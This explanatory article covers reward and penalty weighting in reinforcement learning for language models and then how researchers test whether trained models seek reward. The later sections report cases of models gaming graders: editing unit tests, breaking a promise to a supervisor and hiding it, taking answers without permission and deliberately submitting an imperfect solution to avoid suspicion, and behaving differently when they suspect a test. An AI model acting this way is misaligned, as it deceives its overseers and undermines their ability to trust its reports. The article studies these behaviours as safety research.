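Suppose the training program gives a model one maths problem and samples eight answers. A verifiable reward, here a comparison of each final number with the known solution, marks two of them right. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The policy-gradient update is therefore

Δθ = α × Σ over answers [advantage × Σ over tokens ∇ log π(token | problem and earlier tokens)]

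The check covers only the final number, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nineteen correct steps and one mistake, the update lowers the probability of all twenty. Programs often make several updates from the same batch of answers. PPO and related methods limit the total change by clipping, which typically removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its starting value.

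PPO takes its baseline from a second network that estimates values. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead, so it needs no second network. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the result for the eight answers under three ways of scoring them.

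| Score for right and wrong | Group average | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | After division, right | After division, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 and −1 | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| +1 and −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the average means the choice of zero point makes no difference, and dividing by the standard deviation does the same for the choice of unit. If right answers score 1, the six wrong answers get −0.58 whether an engineer scores them 0 or −1, so the model is penalised for them even when none of the original scores is negative.

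The advantages depend on how hard the problem is. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) derive the general weights in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. If a fraction p of the group is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven are right, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0.

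Without a baseline, where zero falls on the reward scale affects the update again. Each answer's contribution is multiplied by its score, so scores of 1 and 0 leave only the two right answers contributing, while scores of 0 and −1 leave only the six wrong ones. With scores of 101 and 100, the update pushes up the probability of all eight answers almost equally, whether they are right or wrong.

If the program could sample without limit, these updates would all be the same on average. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so raising the total for right answers is the same as lowering the total for wrong ones. In practice, the program samples only a few answers to each problem, and where the reward's zero point is set determines which of those answers it uses in the update.

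### Training on half of the answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained some models only on right answers, each scored +1, and others only on wrong answers, each scored −1. They had to turn off the usual normalisation, which subtracts the batch average from each score, because it would have turned every score into zero.

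Their title uses "negative reinforcement" for penalising wrong answers, which in Skinner's terms is closer to punishment.

They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from a dataset called MATH, sampling eight answers per problem. They then tested the models on separate MATH problems and on two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. A high pass@k for large k means that the model can find a right answer to many problems, even if it rarely does so on the first attempt.

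To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c right ones, and work out the chance that k answers drawn from the n include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two right answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the estimates over all problems. The table gives the resulting percentages for one attempt and for 256.

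| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 256 | AMC, 1 | AMC, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100 |
| Both, GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With a single attempt, the model that learned only from its wrong answers nearly matched the models that learned from both right and wrong ones. With many attempts, it did at least as well as any of them. The model that learned only from right answers also did better than the untrained model with a single attempt, but by 16 attempts it did worse than the untrained model on all three tests.

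AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 53.3% and 50.0% at 256 attempts is one problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess can also count as a solution when a model has 256 attempts. The fall from 96.9% to 91.2% on MATH is better evidence that training on right answers alone narrows what a model can solve.

Qwen3-4B gave a more extreme result. The model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Penalising wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores when thinking, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Rewarding right answers alone brought no improvement and made pass@k on MATH and AMC23 significantly worse. The model evidently had the ability already, and penalties were enough to make it use that ability. This case favours penalties,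 since a model without the ability would have no good answers to turn to when its wrong ones were penalised.

### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by working out what one update does to the model's choice of the next token. The model gives each candidate token a score, the logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a sampled token with probability π and advantage A, the update changes the logits in proportion to

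sampled token: A × (1 − π)

every other token v: −A × π_v

Suppose a model can continue a solution in four ways, each beginning with a different token. The table shows the effect of one large step (size 1) if the model samples the common right method and gets +1, or the common wrong method and gets −1.

| Continuation | Before | After rewarding the common right method | After penalising the common wrong method |
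|---|---|---|---|
| Common right method | 30% | 55.5% | 43.6% |
| Rare right method | 10% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Common wrong method | 50% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Rare wrong method | 10% | 8.3% | 11.9% |

The reward lowers the probability of every alternative, including the other right method. The penalty raises the probability of all three alternatives, and the logits rise most for those that were already more likely. Because the penalty does not distinguish between good and bad alternatives, the rare wrong method gains exactly as much as the rare right one.

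Penalties also have little effect on tokens that already have a high probability. A wrong answer still contains plenty of ordinary grammar and correct arithmetic. If the model gave one of those tokens a probability of 99%, the factor 1 − π shrinks its change to 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the common wrong method. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, which is often used to keep a model's output varied by rewarding it for spreading probability more evenly. The bonus pushes down every highly likely token, right or wrong, and promotes implausible ones.

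Suppose the model has mastered a problem and uses two right methods equally often. In the next batch, five of the eight answers use method A by chance. Training on right answers makes A more likely, so the following batch will probably contain even more of it, and method B may eventually disappear with no gain in accuracy. Training only on wrong answers makes no update, because the model gave no wrong answers. In the experiments, entropy fell quickly when training used only right answers and stayed near its original level when training used only wrong ones. PPO and GRPO came in between.

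Zhu and colleagues then combined reward and penalty in a method they call Weighted-REINFORCE, which multiplies the reward for right answers by 0.1 and leaves the penalty for wrong ones at −1. On MATH, it scored 76.6% with one attempt, the same as PPO, and 96.7% with 256 attempts. On AIME, it scored 10.6% with one attempt and 56.7% with 256.

Weighted-REINFORCE amounts to another choice of zero point for the reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline of 10/11 from scores of 1 and 0 leaves 1/11 for a right answer and −10/11 for a wrong one, which is the same ratio as the method's rewards of 0.1 and −1. Training only on right answers corresponds to a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong answers corresponds to a baseline of 1. GRPO's baseline rises and falls with the model's success rate on each problem.

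### Three base models, three outcomes

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three starting models. They trained for 300 steps on a different set of maths problems and tested rewards alone and penalties alone against DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that uses both.

Their results on variety agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Training on right answers reduced entropy and shortened the model's answers, while training on wrong answers kept entropy up and lengthened them. The researchers also counted short word sequences that had not appeared in the model's earlier answers. Training on wrong answers produced the most, followed by DAPO and then training on right answers.

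They disagree about whether half of the signal is enough.

| Starting model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improves, but less than with both | Improves, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Learns to guess the answer without reasoning | Makes no steady progress and drifts into garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Gets worse | Gets worse |

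Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where penalties had looked best, training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it. The model's training before reinforcement learning included a lot of mathematical reasoning, which may explain why using only the right or only the wrong answers still worked.

The garbled text results from how the update shifts probability. Each penalty moves probability to other tokens, and if those also lead to wrong answers, the next penalty moves it further. After enough steps, the model samples tokens to which it once gave very low probability. Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. Their models became noticeably worse after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but those trained with Weighted-REINFORCE did not. The length of training may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two groups.

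The model guesses because only the final number is graded, so a lucky guess earns as much reward as a full solution. This is reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the model is seeking the grader's approval.

Tang and colleagues also kept both right and wrong answers and multiplied the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Only the ratio between the two weights mattered much, so doubling the weight of right answers had about the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones. Giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones produced the best results on held-out problems, though the researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

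That ratio is much less lopsided than a comparison with the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE suggests. In the group with two right answers out of eight, GRPO's advantages push up by a total of 3.46 and down by the same amount, so halving the upward push gives a ratio of 1 to 2. Weighted-REINFORCE pushes up by a total of 0.2 and down by 6, a ratio of 1 to 30. On a problem that the model solves seven times out of eight, Weighted-REINFORCE pushes up by 0.7 and down by 1.

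Tang and colleagues also propose a more selective method, A3PO. It doubles the advantage of the least likely fifth of the tokens in right answers and the most likely fifth in wrong ones, then gradually removes the extra weight over 200 steps. Averaged over five tests, A3PO beat DAPO by 4.1, 4.6 and 3.3 percentage points on the three models, while Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point. For each method, they reported the training checkpoint with the best average on those same five tests, which probably inflates all the scores and can hide a collapse late in training.

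They removed the extra weight gradually to keep training stable. Engineers usually generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training on wrong answers widened this gap, and larger penalties widened it further. If the gap grows too large, the updates no longer fit the answers and training can collapse.

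### When right and wrong answers share steps

A wrong answer often repeats most of a right one, so penalising it can also make the right one less likely. Deng and colleagues tested this by giving a model a problem, sampling eight answers, making a single GRPO update, and checking whether the right answers had become more likely. They restored the original model before moving to the next problem. The update was supposed to raise the probability of the right answers, but for some problems it barely rose, and for others it fell. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement.

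The probability of the right answers to many of these problems rose several times as much when all the penalties were set to zero. The wrong answers in the worst-affected groups were nearly correct, or had the correct result in the wrong format. A network represents similar steps in similar ways, so penalising a step in a wrong answer also makes a similar step in a right answer less likely.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives two examples from a model that answers questions by searching. In one, the right answer was "North Queensland Cowboys", and a wrong answer differed only in stopping after "North Queensland". GRPO rewards or penalises every token in an answer, so it both rewarded and penalised "North Queensland". In the other, the wrong answer affected training more than the right one because it was long and improbable, which gave it many tokens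 and large updates. The paper links such cases to a spiral in which training collapses. These were the two most severely affected samples at one point in training, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

Unequal weights can make the problem worse. Suppose all eight answers in the group begin with the same correct step. Under GRPO, the pushes on that step sum to 0 before rounding (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58). Under Weighted-REINFORCE, they sum to 2 × 0.1 − 6 × 1 = −5.8. The factor 1 − π keeps the damage small if the model is almost certain of the step, but the damage could be larger if the model is still learning it.

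Removing penalties altogether when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered average performance by 1.3% compared with GRPO. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most reduce the probability of right answers, and they report consistent improvements on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. These models are small, and the measurements of single updates don't show how the effects of many problems combine.

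*ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea using the network's internal representations. For each problem, it finds the 64 directions in which the vectors representing tokens in the right answers vary most. It then measures how much of the vector for each token in a wrong answer lies outside those directions. If little does, the token resembles something in a right answer and its penalty is reduced; if much does, the token keeps most or all of its penalty. Right answers keep a weight of 0.1.

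| Model | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 52.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 61.9% | 64.7% |

The table gives average accuracy over six maths tests, with 16 attempts per problem. On Qwen3-4B, ResRL scored 4.9 percentage points higher than Weighted-REINFORCE, which scored 52.1%. Lin and colleagues report this as a 9.4% improvement, which is the relative gain. They label Weighted-REINFORCE "NSR", short for negative sample reinforcement, although it also learns from right answers. The gains vary between tests. On the MATH500 test, Qwen3-4B scored 77.8% both before training and after ResRL, but 79.9% after GRPO. The maths results come only from Qwen models, so they don't show whether the method depends on what those models already know.

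### Which mistakes are worth learning from

Although nearly correct answers may cause this damage, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues, in a different setting, for penalising convincing mistakes and not only obvious ones. The researchers trained a separate model to write convincing wrong answers. It earned at least 1 for a properly formatted answer with the wrong result, and more if a reward model and a language model acting as judge scored the reasoning highly. A right answer earned only a small amount for clear reasoning. A badly formatted answer earned −1, because otherwise the model could have made its answers wrong simply by leaving out the result.

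They used these answers in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred answers were the target model's own right answers. The table shows average scores over seven tests for models already trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong answers | Plus convincing wrong answers |
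|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

The harm from ordinary wrong answers was clearer than the benefit from convincing ones. The ordinary answers, collected by sampling a model and keeping its failures, made all three models worse. The convincing ones raised average scores by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the average improvement of 2.03% claimed in the paper's abstract.

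These results don't directly contradict the work on shared steps, because DPO compares a right answer with a wrong one from a fixed collection, while GRPO penalises mistakes the model has just made. Both lines of research also suggest that the useful information is at the point where a wrong answer departs from a right one. An obvious blunder teaches little because the model already avoids it, and a penalty spread over a nearly perfect answer falls mostly on good steps. None of these studies tested penalising convincing wrong answers only at the point where they depart from right ones.

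In other cases, the engineer can trust a verdict of "wrong" more than a verdict of "right", since a failed unit test proves that a program has a bug but a pass doesn't rule one out. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that, with Qwen3-4B, 21% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong on one set of programming problems and 65% on another. Rewarding every program that passes would reinforce the wrong ones along with the correct ones.

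The NOPO method trains a model only by penalising wrong answers. It multiplies each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed the check. If two answers out of eight pass, the penalty for each of the other six has a weight of 0.25, which matches the size of the −0.25 that a wrong answer scored 0 received under the group baseline. If none pass, the weight is 0, because there is no sign that the model has a better answer to move towards. The penalty also shrinks once the model is much less likely than the original model to produce the wrong answer, which limits the drift towards garbled text.

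| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.85% | 48.93% | 50.69% | 52.86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.94% | 48.27% | 48.84% | 52.13% |

These are average pass@16 scores on five tests of code, logic and maths. Varied answers raise pass@16, and penalties tend to preserve variety, so the table is a poor guide to accuracy on a single attempt. The check's rejections must also be reliable, as they are with correct unit tests. When Qwen3-4B judged its own maths answers, about 4% of those it rejected were right, and it rejected only about one in eight of the wrong ones.

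### Choosing the weights

To improve accuracy on a single attempt, a practitioner should start by training on both right and wrong answers with a group baseline. Scores of 1 and 0 will then work as well as +1 and −1. Halving the weight of right answers is a reasonable first experiment because it worked best for Tang and colleagues, but the best ratio may differ for another model. If the wrong answers are often nearly right, the practitioner should first make sure the check accepts correct results in unusual formats, then consider weaker penalties on shared steps.

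Variety matters more when the finished system will make many attempts and something, such as a proof checker or a full set of tests, can pick out the right one. A user who sees only one answer gains nothing from a high pass@256. Where variety matters, Weighted-REINFORCE is simple to try, and practitioners should measure pass@k with k set to the number of attempts the system will make. Using penalties alone makes most sense when the check can reliably reject wrong answers but can't confirm right ones. In that case, NOPO's safeguards are worth copying.

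To keep training stable, right answers should retain some weight whenever they are graded reliably, and any extra weight on penalties should fade as training goes on. Rising reward does not by itself show that training is going well, so practitioners should also read samples from every stage. If answers shrink to a bare guess or fill with stray characters, they should stop training or restore the balance between rewards and penalties.

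## Testing whether a trained model seeks reward

A rising reward shows that a model is getting better at passing its checks, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to aim for. The cleaning robot's designer could find out by uncovering the button and letting the robot choose between pressing it and cleaning the room. A language model is harder to test this way, because it may recognise that it is being tested and choose differently as a result.

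### Why good scores don't settle it

Suppose an engineer trains a model on 1,000 programming problems. For 990 of them, the unit tests accept exactly the programs a user would want. The tests for the other ten contain a mistake. For example, the instructions specify rounding prices down, but the tests accept only prices rounded up. A model that follows the instructions passes the tests on 990 problems, while a model that works out what the tests accept passes on all 1,000. Training therefore slightly favours the second model.

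If the engineer then corrects the ten faulty tests, both models pass everything. The correction removes the pressure to aim at passing the tests, but a model that already has this aim still earns full reward, so training does not push it to change. Further correct tests would not reveal the aim either.

Researchers found a simpler version of this problem in a video game. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Telling this apart from seeking the coin requires putting the coin somewhere else. The equivalent test for a language model is to have the grader reward something the user doesn't want.

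### Seeking reward, hacking it and thinking about it

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran such an experiment with OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. This definition is broader than Turner's idea of a reward optimizer, a model that chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

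In an example from a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model may learn to mark difficult unit tests as "skip" because this often earned reward in training, without representing a grader. A model that predicts the grader rewards clear variable names may write clearer code for that reason, without ever searching for a loophole.

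A model can also think about its grader without trying to score well. OpenAI's researchers use the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. For example, a model may suspect that a hidden program will score its answer, guess what would earn a high score, and still do what the user asked. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if the task itself describes how answers will be scored.

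Turner claims that training won't produce agents that primarily value reward, and he doesn't accept reward hacking as evidence against this. A model that stores the expected outputs of the unit tests has found an unintended way to pass them, but it hasn't altered the scoring program or chosen a high score over a finished task. The distinction is sound, but some cases are hard to classify. For example, a model asked to make a function faster might overwrite the timer so that it always shows zero. Whether this is tampering or an unintended solution depends on whether the timer is part of the scoring program or part of the task.

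A model's account of its motives is ambiguous too. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. If a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. Or it may be seeking reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

### What models write about scores

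In March 2026, OpenAI reported metagaming in part of the training run behind its reasoning model o3. That part came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning only to improve capabilities. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test.

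In one example, the model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone might see it, and decided to comply. In another, it wrote that it had to decide what to tell a safety board in order to "maximize final reward". The model also began to search its working environment for the grader more often.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit and faces pressure to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily in this test, although the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also reasoned more about evaluation when it learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not when it learned that a low score would.

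An automatic search can easily miss such reasoning. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was observing or scoring it, and the researchers found this only by reading many transcripts. More metagaming didn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

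Safety training reduced metagaming much more in one test than in another. Between the end of capabilities training and the released version of o3, metagaming fell from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in a coding test with an impossible task, and from 54.9% to 2.7% in Log Falsification. Misaligned actions in Log Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

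Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from its internal use of Codex, a coding tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models and count only written reasoning that a detector flagged.

### Signs inside the model

A model can also represent its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which are reports on the abilities and risks of its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

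Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, it earned less reward and its behaviour changed, mostly in habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. This is evidence that the representation influences behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model would put the grader's wishes above the user's.

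In another example, from Claude Mythos Preview, a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If it had cared only about its immediate score, it would have submitted a perfect solution, unless it expected to lose the score if caught. A model that is well aware of its grader can therefore earn less reward because it is concerned about detection.

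### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test whether a model seeks reward, Højmark and colleagues use further training to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A belief here is a claim that the model reports and may act on. They first have a language model write thousands of articles, memos, training manuals and other documents that treat an invented claim as fact. They then train the model under test to predict the text of these documents. Stating the claim in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may not believe it or may take it for a trap.

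The invented claims concern three choices of Python style: whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch errors and carry on or stop at the first error. The researchers chose these features because neither option is correct in general, so a model has little reason to prefer one except to please somebody.

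The documents describe what people or institutions prefer, but never show an AI model acting on those preferences. If they did, the model might simply copy that behaviour.

Giving the model a single belief isn't enough for the test. If the documents say that the grader rewards comprehensions and the model starts to use more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

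The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about each authority, and then solves the same programming tasks. The measure is

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

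f is the feature (such as comprehensions), G is the grader, and D is the opposing authority. Each rate is the share of answers that contain f. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to follow the grader | 90% | 40% | +50 points |
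| Tends to follow users | 40% | 90% | −50 points |
| Keeps its own style | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The subtraction removes any general preference for comprehensions. A gap of 0 could mean that the model is indifferent to both authorities, or that it learned the claims but doesn't recall them while writing code. The researchers saw the second problem in early trials, where models answered direct questions about the claims correctly but ignored them when programming. They changed the standard training recipe to help models recall the claims more readily.

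For most comparisons, they convert each rate p into log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], before subtracting. On this scale, rises from 50% to 73% and from 95% to 98% are both about 1. Without the conversion, a model that already used comprehensions almost every time could show only a small effect.

### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from the same capabilities-focused run, without safety training, in which OpenAI had observed metagaming. They tested every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. Each of the six pairings had three features and two directions, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

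The researchers then averaged the results over 14 programming tests. Ten of these also posed a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code. The gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three opposing authorities, and the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% each time. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more obedient to every authority in the documents.

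The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. On a set of short Python tasks, the probability of an increase was over 99% for every pairing with the grader. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it was only 17% when users opposed the grader, so the gap there had probably shrunk. The ten moral-conflict tasks gave 30 combinations of a task and an authority opposing the grader, and the probability of an increase was above 95% in 20 of them.

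Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' claims more often, even when they reasoned at the same length. Among the longest fifth of the chains of thought in the ten moral-conflict tasks, the share that mentioned a claim rose from about 1% to 11%. Because a model that recalls the claims more often will act on them more often, whatever its motives, the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers that recalled a claim correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks.

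In the four original programming tests, when the checkpoints' written reasoning mentioned the documents' claims, it almost always referred to the grader's preference and almost never to the other authority's. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that the grader prefers single quotation marks, which the checkpoint then uses, but never that the leadership prefers double ones. A model in that position may be following the only preference it has in mind, rather than consciously choosing the grader over its developers. Reward-seeking could still be the cause, since a model that cares about its grader may think of the grader's preference first.

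### Honesty that depends on the grader

Another experiment used a more serious conflict than the one over quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave the models a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, a model had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the models made the promise and broke it. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

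| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasons that the unit tests will fail if it keeps its word. It makes the promise and breaks it without telling the supervisor. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

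Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise slightly more often than the 87% in the table, so the documents in which the grader rewards completion didn't make it more dishonest. The other set caused the large change by making the model keep its word, even though it had read that the leadership wanted the task done. The result shows that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

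The same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, with a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Both tests used versions of the model without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

### Trying the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. For example, when users opposed the grader, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour.

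The method did less well with the version trained to please users. On three of the four programming tests, it came out slightly in favour of the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the new aim took hold less firmly than in the other two versions. Its gaps moved towards users compared with the original model, but someone who didn't know how it had been trained would still have drawn the wrong conclusion from those three tests.

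A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them with reinforcement learning on programming problems, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

| Model | Before training to reward-hack | After |
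|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more deeply than Kimi K2.5, which fits these results. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models learned something more general than one trick. But these are only two models, and the documents Kimi K2.5 saw were about OpenAI, which didn't develop it.

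Each reported rate comes from a single trained copy. To estimate how much the rate varies between copies, the researchers trained a smaller model five times on different samples of documents. The final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the samples shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so completely new documents could produce a wider range.

### When the prompt gives the test away

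Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes fewer resources. This method detected a preference for the grader at both the early and the late checkpoint of the o3 run, but it didn't reliably show an increase between them. The early checkpoint had the larger gaps in two of the three places where they put the statement.

The results from a newer model, GPT-5.5, were even less stable. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers added a one-line label calling the task a "subtle bug", it instead favoured users over the grader by 5 points and leadership over the grader by 9. One chain of thought mentioned that the grader's preference might be a trap to see whether the model would choose grading over OpenAI.

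The researchers think that models increasingly recognise such prompts as tests, which makes their answers hard to interpret. They also found that the late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goal. Both are plausible reasons to distrust the prompts. But part of the case for the document method is that it found the increase the researchers expected, so its result can't independently confirm that increase.

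The document method may become less reliable too. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model doubted the invented claims, and found one. More capable models may notice more often that the claims are false, and this kind of search would miss any doubts that a model doesn't write down. Because the recipe needed a lot of adjustment, a small gap in a new model could also mean that the documents hadn't worked.

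### From graded tasks to ordinary use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that look as if somebody will score them. Programming problems with unit tests resemble the models' training problems, so a model may try to please a grader on them but not when a user asks for help with a letter. Højmark and colleagues accept this limit and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Most of their tasks were also short and simple.

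It is also uncertain how a reward-seeking model would behave without a grader. It might keep habits that earned reward in training, many of which are useful. Or it might behave well only when it expects someone to check. The second possibility is a serious concern because the late checkpoint's honesty in the promise test changed with its beliefs about what the grader wanted. But the test did not vary whether the model believed a grader was present.

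Openly chasing reward in a test is also some evidence against careful scheming. A model that hid its goals to gain influence after deployment would have little reason to answer 4 when a user asked for an odd number, because developers who saw the answer might retrain it. However, a model could be careless in a toy task and more strategic when the stakes are higher.

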